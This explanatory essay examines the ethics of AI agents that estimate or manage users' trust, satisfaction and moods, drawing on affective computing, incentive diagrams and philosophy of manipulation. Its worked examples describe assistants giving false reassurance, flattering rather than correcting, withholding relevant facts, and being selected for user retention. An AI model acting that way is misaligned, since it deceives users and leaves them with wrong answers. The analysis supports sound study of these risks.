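# The Ethics of AI Agents That Manage Users' Trust, Satisfaction and Mental States

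## What it means to manage a person's state of mind

An AI agent manages a person's state of mind when it chooses what to say or do because of how it will affect that person's trust, mood, satisfaction, beliefs or preferences. Teachers, doctors and salespeople often do this, though not always admirably. Conversational software can do it too, and the ethical dispute is about when that is acceptable.

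Suppose someone working on a household budget asks an assistant why the total in a spreadsheet looks wrong. The assistant replies with five paragraphs on how spreadsheets add up ranges of cells, and the person curtly replies that this doesn't help. The assistant might take the curt reply as a sign of frustration with long answers and say in one line that the sum leaves out row 14. Or it might detect the same frustration and say whatever will end it, perhaps that the total is fine. The person then relaxes, thanks it and closes the file without correcting the sum.

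### The loop behind both versions

In both versions, the agent observes what the person says or does, infers a state of mind from it, chooses an action, and then repeats the loop. Rosalind Picard, who worked on computers and emotion at the MIT Media Laboratory, gave an early sketch of this loop in *Toward computers that recognize and respond to user emotion* (2000). In her example, a computer offers help at a bad moment, and the user ignores it, then frowns, then glares. A "savvy computer" would infer that the user disliked the interruption, stop, record the context and learn from the reaction. Picard added that no such computer existed yet.

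Picard distinguished two channels for the observing step. In the first, people deliberately report their feelings. For example, a member of her laboratory fitted a coffee machine with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and logged which of the machine's 31 operating states it was in at each press. In the second, sensors detect signs of feeling, such as a furrowed brow or the pressure of a hand on a mouse, while the person does something else. Asking for reports interrupts people, and students preoccupied with their confusion in a lecture forgot to press the button that would have alerted the lecturer. Sensing avoids the interruption, but its readings are easier to misinterpret, and some people dislike a machine detecting feelings they did not know they had expressed. In a text conversation, the user's words serve as both channels at once.

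Inference is the weak step, because nobody can observe a person's state of mind directly. Picard's group made a computer mouse appear to stick while people raced through puzzles for a prize, and trained an algorithm to tell the sticky episodes from the smooth ones by skin conductivity and blood volume pressure. It beat chance for 21 of 24 users but still made many mistakes. Language models have made inference much more convenient, but not dependable. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) had three models that accept audio (GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) score the same call-centre conversations repeatedly, and only 31 of 213 metrics met the study's criteria for reliability. Some of the unstable metrics were still useful when averaged over many conversations, but an agent that adapts on the spot can't average this way,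 and may be responding to measurement error rather than a real change of mood. These models are no longer recent, and newer ones may do better, but even a score that comes out the same every time can be wrong.

In AI, an *agent* is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them toward a goal with some independence. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that compares prices, picks items and completes the checkout for its user. An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, for instance to shorten its reply when the user seems annoyed. Developers can use *reinforcement learning* to produce a policy without writing the rules by hand. They let the agent act, score the results with a number called the *reward*, and adjust the agent so that behaviour that earned more reward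 becomes more likely. The reward is sometimes a poor measure of what the developers want. Gabriel and colleagues describe an agent in a boat-racing game that raised its score by repeatedly crashing into objects that awarded points, instead of completing the race.

If a thumbs-up from the user replaced those points, the line about row 14 might earn one, but so might the false reassurance, which takes less work to produce.

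The two versions of the budget story differ at the second observation. An agent that only *estimates* the user's state treats a calmer message as evidence that its guess was right and the short answer was useful. An agent that *manages* the state (engineers would say *optimises* it) aims to make the user calmer, and treats the message as evidence that it succeeded. A transcript will not always show which the agent is doing, because an agent that shortens its answer only to lower irritation may also happen to help. The difference is what the agent selected the action for, which in a trained system depends on the training objective.

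### States that come apart

A *user state* is anything in a person's mind that affects how they act or judge. Several such states matter here, as do some things that are not states of mind. Treating one of these as a measure of another causes many problems.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) drew on many competing definitions of *trust* to produce the one now standard in the study of automation. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. It distinguishes trust from reliance, which is behaviour. An operator may trust an autopilot but not rely on it because there is no time to engage it. *Trustworthiness* is the system's quality of deserving trust. *Satisfaction* is how pleased the person is with the exchange. A person's *preferences* are the options they would choose over others. *Wellbeing*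 is how well their life goes for them over a period longer than a conversation, and it can suffer without their noticing. *Autonomy* is a person's capacity to direct their life by their own values and reasons.

In the bad version of the budget story, the user ends up satisfied and trusts the assistant a little more than before. But their preference for a correct total is unmet, and their wellbeing suffers later in the month, when a payment bounces. The assistant also slightly harms their autonomy, even if the figure turns out to be nearly right, because they planned their spending around a number it endorsed to soothe them.

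A system can mislead people who trust it even if it never flatters them. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. People can also trust a system too little, as when some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and missed out on the benefits of automation. Lee and See call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do, *overtrust* when it exceeds that, and *distrust* when it falls short.

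The mismatch is easy to produce because trust responds to things that have no obvious link to capability. In the studies that Lee and See review, cool colours and a balanced layout raised people's trust in an interface, and a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy. A designer can therefore increase trust somewhat without improving the product.

Something similar holds for frustration. In *This Computer Responds to User Frustration*, Klein, Moon and Picard (1999) recruited 70 people to try out a web game for a chance to win $100. For half of them, the character kept freezing while the clock ran on. After five minutes, a program gave each person one of three questionnaires about the game. The first left feelings out, the second let people complain, and the third asked how frustrated they were and replied with matching sympathy, including an apology from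 "this computer" for its part in the experience. Everyone then played again without freezes, for at least three minutes and up to twenty. Although the researchers had made the game dull on purpose and offered nothing for extra play, people who had received sympathy played significantly longer than those who answered the other questionnaires. Letting people complain did no better than ignoring their feelings.

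Klein and colleagues took longer play as a sign of relief and found no evidence that irritation explained it. Their reading is plausible, but the measure is indirect and the effect also appeared among people whose game had never frozen. The sympathy may have increased general goodwill toward the program as much as it relieved frustration. Either way, the questionnaire did not fix the game. Picard, writing about the experiment a year later, called the findings disturbing, in part because firms could use the technique to manipulate customers' feelings. A visitor had told her that their computer company surveyed its customers and found that those who had problems and received good support were more likely to buy the brand again than those who had no problems. This second-hand account is weak evidence, but it shows why a company might find it cheaper to improve customers' feelings than to fix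 the fault.

### Where the practice came from

The earliest systems of this kind tried to learn about users without changing them. Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, described Grundy, a program that recommended novels the way a good librarian would. Rich thought it unwise to rely heavily on questions, since psychological experiments suggested that people report poorly on themselves. Grundy instead asked for a few words of self-description and filled in the rest from stereotypes, clusters of traits that tend to go together. It inferred from the name John that a new reader was a man, and from that guessed that he would like suspense and fast plots and dislike romance. It gave each guess a confidence rating, recorded its reasons, and revised its model of the reader when he turned a suggestion down.

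Affective computing added the possibility of influencing users' emotions, which was one of the field's aims from the start. Picard (1997), who named the field in *Affective Computing*, defined it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions".

Research on automation supplied a standard for judging such influence on trust. Engineers had often seen operators of aircraft and process plants trust automation too much or too little, and Lee and See's leading recommendation was to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". Two decades later, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, apply the same standard to agents built on language models. They would judge success by whether people delegate, check and step in at the right times, and they reject user approval as a sufficient measure. This standard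 is demanding for a commercial product, because meeting it will sometimes mean that people use the product less.

### Why agents make the question sharper

Grundy worked from a first name and a short list of adjectives, and its contact with the reader ended after it suggested a book. Mirsky and colleagues ask what happens when a personal assistant has access to someone's calendar and email, learns their priorities over time, and arranges their week without waiting for each instruction. Such an assistant has far more information to draw inferences from. It can also try an approach on Monday and see by Friday how the person responded. It can do this hundreds of times with the same person, so effects too small to notice in one exchange have time to accumulate. The assistant also decides what the person sees, and Mirsky and colleagues warn that it may present information selectively to steer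 its user's decisions, which it can do without saying anything false.

Gabriel and colleagues write that even as people act through their assistants, "the assistants act on them". They also observe that the developer is always present as a third party, whose goals may differ from the user's. A friend who cheers someone up to prolong a visit at least wants the company, but when an assistant does the same, the purpose may be to raise a firm's usage figures.

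In 2000, Picard guessed that a customer-service agent that kept offering sympathy without solving the problem would soon lose its effect, because customers would catch on. She thought an agent in the role of a friend might keep its effect indefinitely, since people do not expect friends to fix things. Memory and months of conversation move an assistant from the customer-service role toward the role of a friend.

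Developers have begun to score states of mind such as trust. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) includes a test suite, Proactivity-Gym, in which an automated judge reads a log of an agent's interactions with a *simulated user* (a language model playing the person) and rates how much that user would trust the agent. The judge's instructions sensibly forbid it to accept the agent's own claim that a task succeeded. But they also list, as components of trust, personal attachment, ranging from liking the system to loving it, and faith that it will perform in untested situations. Both can rise without the agent becoming more reliable. This does little harm in a test whose results people read carefully, but if the same score were used as a reward in training, it would reward the agent for increasing attachment as well as for competence.

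### Four positions

The strictest view is that an agent should never make a person's state of mind its goal. It may estimate frustration in order to write a clearer answer, but it must never count reduced frustration as success. This view is appealing because an agent that isn't trying to calm the user has no motive to reassure them falsely. But the rule also seems to forbid calming someone in a panic. It seems to forbid deliberately lowering the trust of a user who relies on the agent too much, which Lee and See's standard appears to require. A defender can reply that the agent should state its error rate plainly and let the user decide how much to trust it.

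Others would allow the aim when the person benefits. This view fits the conditions that Gabriel and colleagues set for relationships with agents. They say the relationship should benefit the user, respect autonomy, show appropriate care and support long-term flourishing, and that satisfying short-term preferences is not enough. Whether the aim is acceptable then depends largely on who judges the benefit, and over what period. The players in Klein's experiment received kind words and spent longer on a boring game, and it is hard to say whether they benefited overall.

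A third view is based on consent. Picard's group built a wearable music player that learned from skin conductivity which songs calmed its wearer and which were energising. It was designed to try to "pep up" the wearer only when instructed "directly or indirectly", and the wearer could switch it off. Few people would object to this device, even though its purpose is to change the wearer's mood. But an indirect instruction can leave it unclear what the person has agreed to. Someone who tells an assistant to be supportive has agreed to something, but probably not to everything the system might learn to do in order to be supportive. An agent that can change what a person wants might also change what they will agree to.

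The remaining position is that influence is unavoidable, so only its kind matters. Every reply has a length, a tone and an order of presentation, and if even the colours of a screen affect trust, no way of answering is neutral. Supporters of this view distinguish influence that works by giving people reasons and evidence from influence that gets around their judgement, though philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins. Someone who holds the strict view will answer that foreseeing an effect is different from pursuing it. That distinction seems right for a person but is harder to apply to a trained system, whose developers may never have decided which effects it would pursue.

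These views can be combined, and Picard combined two of them when she wrote that the technology would succeed best in the service of users' needs, under their control and for their benefit. They still lead to different judgments of ordinary behaviour. Suppose the assistant in the budget story names row 14 and then adds, purely to soothe, that this is an easy mistake to make. Someone who holds the strict view will object to the remark. Someone who cares about benefit will probably welcome it, while someone who cares about consent will want to know whether the user asked for reassurance or only for help with the spreadsheet. Someone who cares only about the kind of influence will check whether the mistake really is easy to make.

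## The difference between estimating a mental state and optimising it

Whether an assistant only estimates its user's mood or also tries to change it depends on where the system's design uses the mood. There are four possible places, and the assistant in the budget story could use its guess that the user is frustrated in any of them.

### Four places for a user state

An assistant can use its guess about a user's mental state to interpret a request. "It's still wrong" might refer to a new problem if the user is calm, but it more likely means the last fix failed if the user is frustrated. The assistant can also use the guess to choose the tone or timing of a reply. Someone in a hurry can use one line more easily than five paragraphs, and may prefer to hear about a second error after dealing with the first.

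An assistant can also *plan around* frustration because it affects what users do later. If the assistant earns reward for every task it completes in a month, and annoyed users stop bringing it tasks, keeping users content is a means to more reward. Finally, the developer can make contentment *the reward*, for instance by awarding a point whenever a classifier labels the user's next message as satisfied.

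An assistant interprets a message and chooses its tone based on the user's state before the reply, while planning and reward concern the user's state after it. Both are called "frustration", but they are separate variables because a reply can affect only the later one.

Tone is where a design can most easily slip from estimating a user's mental state to optimising it. If a short answer scores well because calm users accept whatever they get, rather than because it is easier to act on, the assistant is already optimising for the user's calm.

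### Drawing the incentive

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to check a design for this problem before anyone runs it. The method uses a *causal influence diagram*, a graph with one node for the agent's decision, one or more for its *utility* (the quantity it maximises, here the reward), and others for whatever else matters. Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. An arrow into the decision node comes from something the agent knows when it chooses.

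The diagram can reveal two kinds of incentive. A variable has a *response incentive* if every best-scoring policy adjusts its decision when that variable changes. It has an *instrumental control incentive* if the agent can affect its utility by influencing that variable. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), a forerunner of the same work, illustrates both with a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, and attendance affects the results, so the lecturer has a control incentive on attendance. The number of graduate students in the class also affects attendance. The lecturer can take that number into account but cannot change it, so it has only a response incentive. Student illness matters too, but nobody can know about it in advance or prevent it, so it has neither.

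Carey and colleagues developed these definitions because an earlier one included outcomes that an agent had no way to influence. Under the earlier definition, a chess program always had an incentive to control whether its opponent resigned immediately, even if it could not cause the resignation. Similarly, an assistant would score better if its users arrived cheerful, but it cannot affect their mood before they arrive.

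The exact test for an instrumental control incentive on a variable X keeps a best-scoring policy's decision, and the decision's effects by routes other than X, but gives X the value it would have had under some alternative decision d. The agent has the incentive if this changes expected utility, so that E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U], for every best-scoring policy. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. The test gives the following results for the four places.

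| Use of the user's state | Chain of arrows | Control incentive on the state? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting a request | present state → reply → reward | No |
| Adapting tone or timing | present state → reply → reward | No, if the reply does not earn its reward by changing the state |
| Planning around it | reply → later state → later reward | Possible |
| Rewarding it | reply → later state → reward | Possible, and hard to avoid |

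A diagram can show only that an incentive is possible. If users came back at the same rate whatever their mood, the chain in the planning row would have no effect and there would be no incentive. Determining whether an incentive exists and whether it outweighs the others requires numbers.

### Correction or flattery

Suppose a user shows the assistant a savings plan with a mistake in it. An honest correction has a task value of 8 and a user satisfaction of 5, while flattery has a task value of 4 and a satisfaction of 9. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. In the reward, the developer gives satisfaction a weight of w and task value a weight of 1 − w. Correction then scores 8 − 3w and flattery scores 4 + 5w. They tie at 6.5 when w is 0.5, and flattery scores higher at any greater w.

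The incentive to control satisfaction is present well before that point. At a weight of 0.3, correction scores 7.1 and flattery 5.5. If the agent still corrected the user but the user had the satisfaction that flattery would have produced, the score would rise to 8.3. Because 8.3 differs from 7.1, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on satisfaction even when it chooses the honest action. It gains from any wording that corrects the mistake and pleases the user more, which might mean ordinary courtesy or burying the correction under so much praise that the user misses it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their graphical results can't compare the strength of different incentives, but the outcome here depends on that strength.

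Even with w set to 0, flattery can still score higher than correction if the reward extends beyond the present conversation. Within that conversation, satisfaction no longer affects the score, and correction scores 8 to flattery's 4. But suppose the reward also counts a second task worth 8, and satisfied users are more likely to bring one. If the user returns with probability 0.4 after a correction and always returns after flattery, correction has an expected score of 8 + 0.4 × 8 = 11.2, and flattery has 4 + 8 = 12.

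In the thought experiment, the agent still gives the flattering reply, but the user feels and behaves as they would have after a correction. The expected score then falls from 12 to 7.2. The flattering reply's advantage therefore comes from the user's satisfaction, which accounts for the whole difference of 4.8 even though it is not a term in the reward.

Correction would earn more reward than flattery if the user's future tasks were worth less than about 6.7, or if more than half of corrected users returned. But the long relationship that makes a personal assistant valuable also increases the future reward it could lose by displeasing its user. If an assistant kept a user for months and the user's later tasks were worth 100 in total, flattery would earn 104 and correction 48.

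*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) argues that leaving a state out of the reward is not enough when the state interacts with things the reward does include. It calls a state *delicate* if it is both subtle and manipulable. A state is *subtle* if it is hard to write a reward for, perhaps because nobody can defend a ranking of its possible values, or because nobody trusts the designers to write the ranking down. A state is *manipulable* if deliberate action can easily push it somewhere harmful. The paper's main examples are political beliefs and preferences, but satisfaction and trust seem to qualify as well. More satisfaction is not always better, for instance when it comes from flattery, and a few kind words can raise it. The paper therefore favours using path-specific objectives to remove the agent's reason to control a delicate state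 over searching for the right amount of that state to reward.

### Intended, foreseen and selected for

An assistant that corrects the savings plan may predict that the user will be annoyed. The annoyance is *foreseen*, but the assistant doesn't make the correction to cause it, and would make the same correction if the user took it cheerfully. When the planning assistant flatters the user to bring them back, the user's pleasure is *intended*, in the sense that it is part of the reason for the choice. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intention formally on this basis. The paper uses the definition to infer the intentions of reinforcement learning agents and language models from their behaviour, without having to settle whether such systems have minds.

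Farquhar and colleagues use a looser definition, under which an agent intentionally influences a state if it influences the state and has an incentive over it. Oddly, the honest agent at a weight of 0.3 would then count as intentionally leaving the user less pleased, because it has an incentive over satisfaction and its correction leaves satisfaction at 5. Everitt and colleagues mention a narrower definition from earlier work, which counts only the variables that determine what the best policy does. The looser definition seems more useful for screening designs, where a false alarm does little harm, and the narrower one for deciding whether an agent flattered someone on purpose.

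Training can also select for an effect that is not part of any reason the finished agent has for acting. For example, if conversations containing flattery led to more return visits, and so to more reward, training would make flattery more likely. The resulting agent may simply flatter people who show it their plans, without predicting who will come back.

In principle, a tester can distinguish planned flattery from a trained habit by changing the facts. Suppose the agent learns that the user will close their account tomorrow, whatever it replies. An agent that flatters as part of a plan should switch to correction, because only the present task now counts, and correction scores 8 on it while flattery scores 4. An agent that flatters from habit will probably keep flattering. Real systems may combine planning and habit, and one such test would be weak evidence either way.

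Even if nobody intends the habitual flatterer's flattery, it differs from an ordinary side effect because training selects for it. An ordinary side effect doesn't adapt when circumstances change, but continued training adjusts the system's behaviour to keep producing the effect it selects for. If users learn to discount praise, further training on the same reward will favour whatever still brings them back, perhaps subtler praise. This is a good reason to judge effects selected for in training more like intended effects than like foreseen ones, and to hold the people who chose the reward responsible for them.

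### Objections to the distinction

An agent can estimate a user's mental state without optimising it, even if it can't avoid influencing that state. Everitt and colleagues exclude side effects from their definition of a control incentive. An agent has no control incentive over a variable unless the variable affects utility, even if every best-scoring policy moves it in the same direction. With a weight of 0 and no second task, the honest correction still changes how the user feels, but the agent gains nothing from that change.

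The objection shows that removing the incentive may not be enough to protect people. Farquhar and colleagues add a third condition, that the state be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but stays shut when used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while influences pull them in many directions.

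A simulation by Farquhar and colleagues shows what happens when stability fails. It had ten types of user and ten types of article, and a recommender earned a reward of 1 for each click. They assumed that users grow more interested in whatever they see. Preferences drifted even when the recommender chose articles at random, and they drifted faster under an accurate recommender because it showed people the same topics more often. Since the drift was built in, the simulation can't show that real readers behave this way, but it does show that a designer who removes the incentive to change preferences still needs evidence that they are stable. Farquhar and colleagues admit that stability seems hard to prove, though one bad outcome can disprove it.

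Another objection concerns models that only predict. Suppose a model estimates how satisfied a user would be with a given reply and is rewarded only for accuracy. On its own, it doesn't influence anyone. But a programmer can have an assistant draft ten replies, use the model to score them, and send the one with the highest score. The combined system now optimises satisfaction, although the predictor hasn't changed. The four places therefore describe how a whole system uses an estimate, and a diagram of the predictor alone will omit the relevant chain of arrows.

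Prediction can create the incentive by itself if the predictions determine what people see. Everitt and colleagues discuss a recommender that chooses posts to obtain clicks. It may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on, so posts that stir strong feelings can raise the click rate. They also describe a design in which the recommender gains nothing by changing users' opinions. It is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separate model, which estimates what the user would have clicked before any of the recommender's posts changed their opinions. The design fails if the model's training data already include the effect of earlier posts.

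The most damaging objection to any assurance about an agent's reward concerns how developers choose which version to release. Suppose a company trains twenty versions of an assistant on task value within a single conversation, so none has a reason to manage satisfaction. By chance, some flatter more than others. The company tries all twenty on customers and releases the one that most people are still using a month later. On the numbers above, a version that always flatters keeps every user, and one that always corrects keeps 40 per cent. The planning agent scored flattery only slightly higher than correction, at 12 to 11.2, because it still counted task value. Selection by retention ignores task value, so it favours the flatterer much more strongly.

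The agent in this story has no control incentive on satisfaction, but the company does. The chain of arrows appears when the diagram treats the company's choice of version as the decision and retention as the utility. The recommender simulation had a similar structure. Each recommender learned to predict clicks, and every ten steps a separate procedure replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. To remove the incentive over preferences, Farquhar and colleagues changed the score used for this copying. An audit of a deployed assistant should therefore cover how the company chose between versions as well as what each version's training rewarded, because an accurate account of the reward alone could miss the optimisation.

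### How repeatable the readings are

All four uses depend on an estimate of the user's state. In a study by Krzemińska and colleagues, only 31 of 213 measures met the criteria for reliability, which gives some idea of how far an agent can depend on a single estimate. The researchers divided 15 anonymised call-centre conversations in Polish, totalling 52 minutes, into 552 segments. Three models received the audio and a carefully prepared transcript, so that transcription errors would not distort the comparison. Each model scored every segment four times with the same instructions and a low randomness setting. The measures ranged from word counts to frustration and personality traits.

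The researchers measured repeatability with the *intraclass correlation coefficient*, which compares how much scores differ between segments with how much they differ when the model scores the same segment again. If B is the variation between segments and W the variation between repeated runs (both as mean squares), the coefficient for a single reading after four runs is (B − W) / (B + 3W). It equals 1 when every run gives the same scores and 0 when repeated runs vary as much as different segments do. For the average of the four runs, the coefficient is (B − W) / B. If B is five times W, the coefficient is 0.5 for a single reading and 0.8 for the average, so averaging can make an unreliable measure look fairly reliable.

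Krzemińska and colleagues set 0.9 as the threshold for a rating of excellent. With single readings, 46 measures reached it using Gemini 2.0 Flash, 88 using GPT-4o audio and 126 using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Thirty-one measures reached it with all three models, and averaging four runs raised this number to 89. Even 31 may overstate how well the technique works, since many of the most consistent measures were counts of words, questions or turns, which ordinary software can produce without any insight into the caller.

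The results for emotion were more uneven. Repeated readings of how positive or negative a caller sounded agreed well, with coefficients between 0.88 and 0.93 across the three models. For the change in that mood from one turn to the next, the coefficients were 0.05, −0.03 and 0.25, which is close to no repeatability. This is partly expected, because subtracting one uncertain reading from another keeps the errors in both but cancels most of what the readings share. The coefficient would also be low if callers' moods hardly changed during these short calls. The repeatability of frustration scores varied by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated its scores perfectly, but the coefficients for the other two were only 0.55 and 0.66.

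Newer models were not always better. Gemini 2.0 Flash rated a speaker's extraversion almost identically each time, with a coefficient of 0.998, but its successor's coefficient was 0.72. A company that upgrades its model could therefore make some of its readings less dependable without noticing, which is why Krzemińska and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring.

These figures don't measure accuracy, because the study had no independent record of how the callers felt. The closest substitute was a comparison between the models. If two models give steady but different values for the same measure, at least one of them must be consistently wrong. Only 9 of the 31 measures that were steady in every model showed near-ideal agreement in value across all three pairs of models, as did 19 of the 89 that were steady after averaging.

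### Acting on a wrong reading

A wrong estimate usually does the least damage when the agent uses it to interpret a request. If the agent takes a terse user for an angry one, it may misunderstand a message, but the user can say so. If it misjudges its tone, it may offer unwanted sympathy, which is irritating but easy to notice. Some mistakes are more serious, such as taking a panicking user for a calm one, but in most cases the user's next message gives the agent a chance to correct itself.

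An agent that manages moods has to measure whether its last reply made the user feel better. Readings of such changes were the least reliable, and repeated readings barely agreed with one another. The agent may therefore treat a random rise in the score as proof that soothing works, and then soothe someone who needed a correction. Krzemińska and colleagues argue that developers should recalibrate unstable measures or keep them out of an agent's autonomous decisions.

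When the agent plans ahead, a small error can reverse its choice. In the example with the second task, correction is the better policy if more than half of corrected users return. Suppose the true share is 60 per cent but the agent estimates 40. It will choose flattery, which has an expected score of 12, over correction, which has an expected score of 12.8. The user gets a worse answer and the agent gets less reward.

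When a classifier's estimate of the user's mental state is used as the reward, the kind of error matters more than its size. Random errors largely cancel over thousands of conversations and mostly just slow training, but consistent errors don't cancel, because training favours whichever replies score well, including those the classifier overrates. For example, a classifier that scores resigned politeness as satisfaction would reward an agent for wearing its users down. The disagreement that remained between models after averaging suggests that consistent errors are common.

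A more accurate classifier would reduce these errors and help any agent that uses the estimate to understand a request or choose a tone. It would not protect the person with the savings plan, because in the original version of that example the agent flatters precisely because it knows both probabilities exactly.

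## What makes an influence on someone's mind manipulative

An assistant that flatters the owner of a faulty savings plan chooses its words for their effect on the owner's mind. Any good tutor does the same with a student, so this alone can't make an influence manipulative. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that picks the order of maths exercises. The system has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive.

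Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. But some influences between the two, such as wearing a good suit to an interview, are not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) surveys philosophers' attempts to define manipulation more precisely. Most avoid defining it simply as wrongful influence, because that would not help anyone work out which influences are wrong.

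### Four cases

Suppose a woman has an AI assistant that reads her email and answers her questions. In a case we can call *Delay*, a landlord rejects her flat application at nine in the morning. The assistant infers from her messages that she is already upset, so it waits to tell her until the evening, when she seems calm. She could not have done anything about the rejection in the meantime.

In *Warmth*, she asks about the tax on a small pension. The assistant often gets such questions wrong, but it answers in the assured, kindly manner of an old family accountant because that makes people accept its answers. Mirsky and colleagues note that language agents can produce confidence and apparent empathy whether or not they have shown any competence.

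In *Selection*, she is deciding whether to renew a yearly subscription sold by the company that makes the assistant. The assistant lists four advantages, all true, but leaves out that someone who uses the service as rarely as she does would spend less by paying month by month.

In *Schedule*, a user is learning Spanish with an assistant that praises her after every fifth exercise, however well she did. She read about this schedule in the settings and left it on.

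### Hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. In *Online Manipulation* (2018), they call the core of this idea "hidden influence", meaning influence that the person is not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of.

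The best argument for this account is that people can discount or resist an influence they notice. Autonomy may require people to examine their own motives critically, and they can't examine an influence they don't notice. The account handles misdirection, gaslighting and *Selection* well.

Defining manipulation as covert influence handles nagging and guilt trips poorly, because both are hard to miss. Some philosophers reply that the manipulator's intentions are what must be hidden, but this doesn't help, since a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the method nor the aim. Carroll and colleagues defend covertness differently. They count an influence that someone is aware of as persuasion if the person assents to it and as coercion if the person doesn't. This seems too simple, because a parent who buys the phone to end the nagging has not come to agree that the teenager needs it,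 and could still have refused.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, settle for covertness as a proxy for manipulation. More covert influence is, on average, more manipulative, but the proxy can fail because some manipulation, such as guilt-tripping, can be done openly. Researchers also disagree about how hidden influence harms its target. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a technology reduces autonomy needs empirical evidence.

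### Damage to reasoning

Other accounts start from the idea that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Taken literally, this covers subliminal advertising, if it worked as popularly imagined, and little else. It excludes guilt trips, for example, because their targets still deliberate. A looser version counts any non-rational influence on a decision as manipulative. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". But graphic pictures of diseased lungs influence smokers without telling them anything new, and few people would call the pictures manipulative. Treating fitting emotional appeals as a kind of reason could exempt the pictures, but it leaves the original problem of saying which appeals are fitting.

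More recent versions concern influence that makes reasoning worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Massimo Renzo's version as especially sophisticated. On his account, the manipulator exploits the target's ability to respond to reasons rather than switching it off, so the target's own thinking leads where the manipulator wants. This fits *Selection*, in which the woman reasons sensibly from four true facts to the wrong conclusion.

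An account of manipulation should also include emotion. Farina argues in *From knowing too little to knowing too much* that emotions help people see which of their values are at stake in a decision, so a system that can induce an emotion can interfere with the decision. Farina accepts that a system may also do good this way, for example by helping someone control an emotion they want to control.

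The unsolved problem for this account is which reasons a person should respond to. A guilt trip that gets a man to visit his lonely grandmother may make him respond better to moral reasons but worse to reasons of self-interest. Until it is clear which kind counts, the account can't be used to tell whether the guilt trip manipulated him.

### Falling short of a standard

Robert Noggle's 1996 account is probably the most influential in this debate. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) sets it out in detail. Noggle compared beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. A belief should be true and relevant, a desire should fit what the person believes they have reason to do, and an emotion should draw attention to what matters most in the situation. On this account, manipulating someone means deliberately moving their levers away from those settings.

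Noggle judges whether an influence is manipulative by the influencer's own ideals for the other person's state of mind. He rejected objective ideals, at least for emotions, because reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance. He rejected the target's ideals because influencers often don't know them, and so couldn't tell whether they were manipulating anyone. Using the influencer's ideals is attractive because it treats manipulation like lying. Someone who sincerely passes on a falsehood isn't a liar, and on Noggle's account someone who sincerely tries to improve another person's state of mind isn't a manipulator, however mistaken they are.

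Werner argues this point with two characters. One is a racist school principal who speaks to a student with elaborate condescension because he sincerely believes she ought to feel afraid. The other, Egon, believes other people's minds are in their ideal state when they serve him. He lies to people and plays on their feelings, but never moves them away from what he thinks is ideal for them, so on Noggle's account he can never manipulate anyone. Werner concludes that Noggle can't ignore whether the influencer's ideals are valid.

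An agent that earns reward only for user satisfaction is much like Egon. If such an agent has any standard for a user's mind, it is the state that earns the most reward. Using the developers' standards instead may not solve the problem, because some developers may sincerely believe that attachment to their product is good for people. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, use objective standards, which deal with Egon's case but raise the disagreements that Noggle wanted to avoid.

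### Indifference to reasons

Moti Gorin defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if it leaves the target's rationality intact. Michael Klenk does not require the influence to be deliberate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that manipulators disregard whether their method reveals any reason for the target to think, feel or act as the manipulators wish. Claudia Mills similarly wrote that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one.

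This account covers people who have no wish to mislead but will say whatever works. Farina, who draws on Klenk, compares someone who spreads lies on social media with someone who spreads the same claims without caring whether they are true. Both wrong the people who believe them. The account also suits trained agents, because we can look for indifference in their training. A reward that measures only satisfaction doesn't distinguish a true reassurance from a false one.

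However, much kind behaviour is just as indifferent to whether it gives people reasons. A host who makes small talk to put a shy guest at ease doesn't ask whether it gives the guest a reason to relax. Shlomo Cohen accepts that using non-rational influence to quell someone's insecurities is manipulation, and concludes that manipulation is not even typically bad. Anyone who wants to keep "manipulative" as a criticism needs to explain why it doesn't apply to the host.

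### Playing on a weakness

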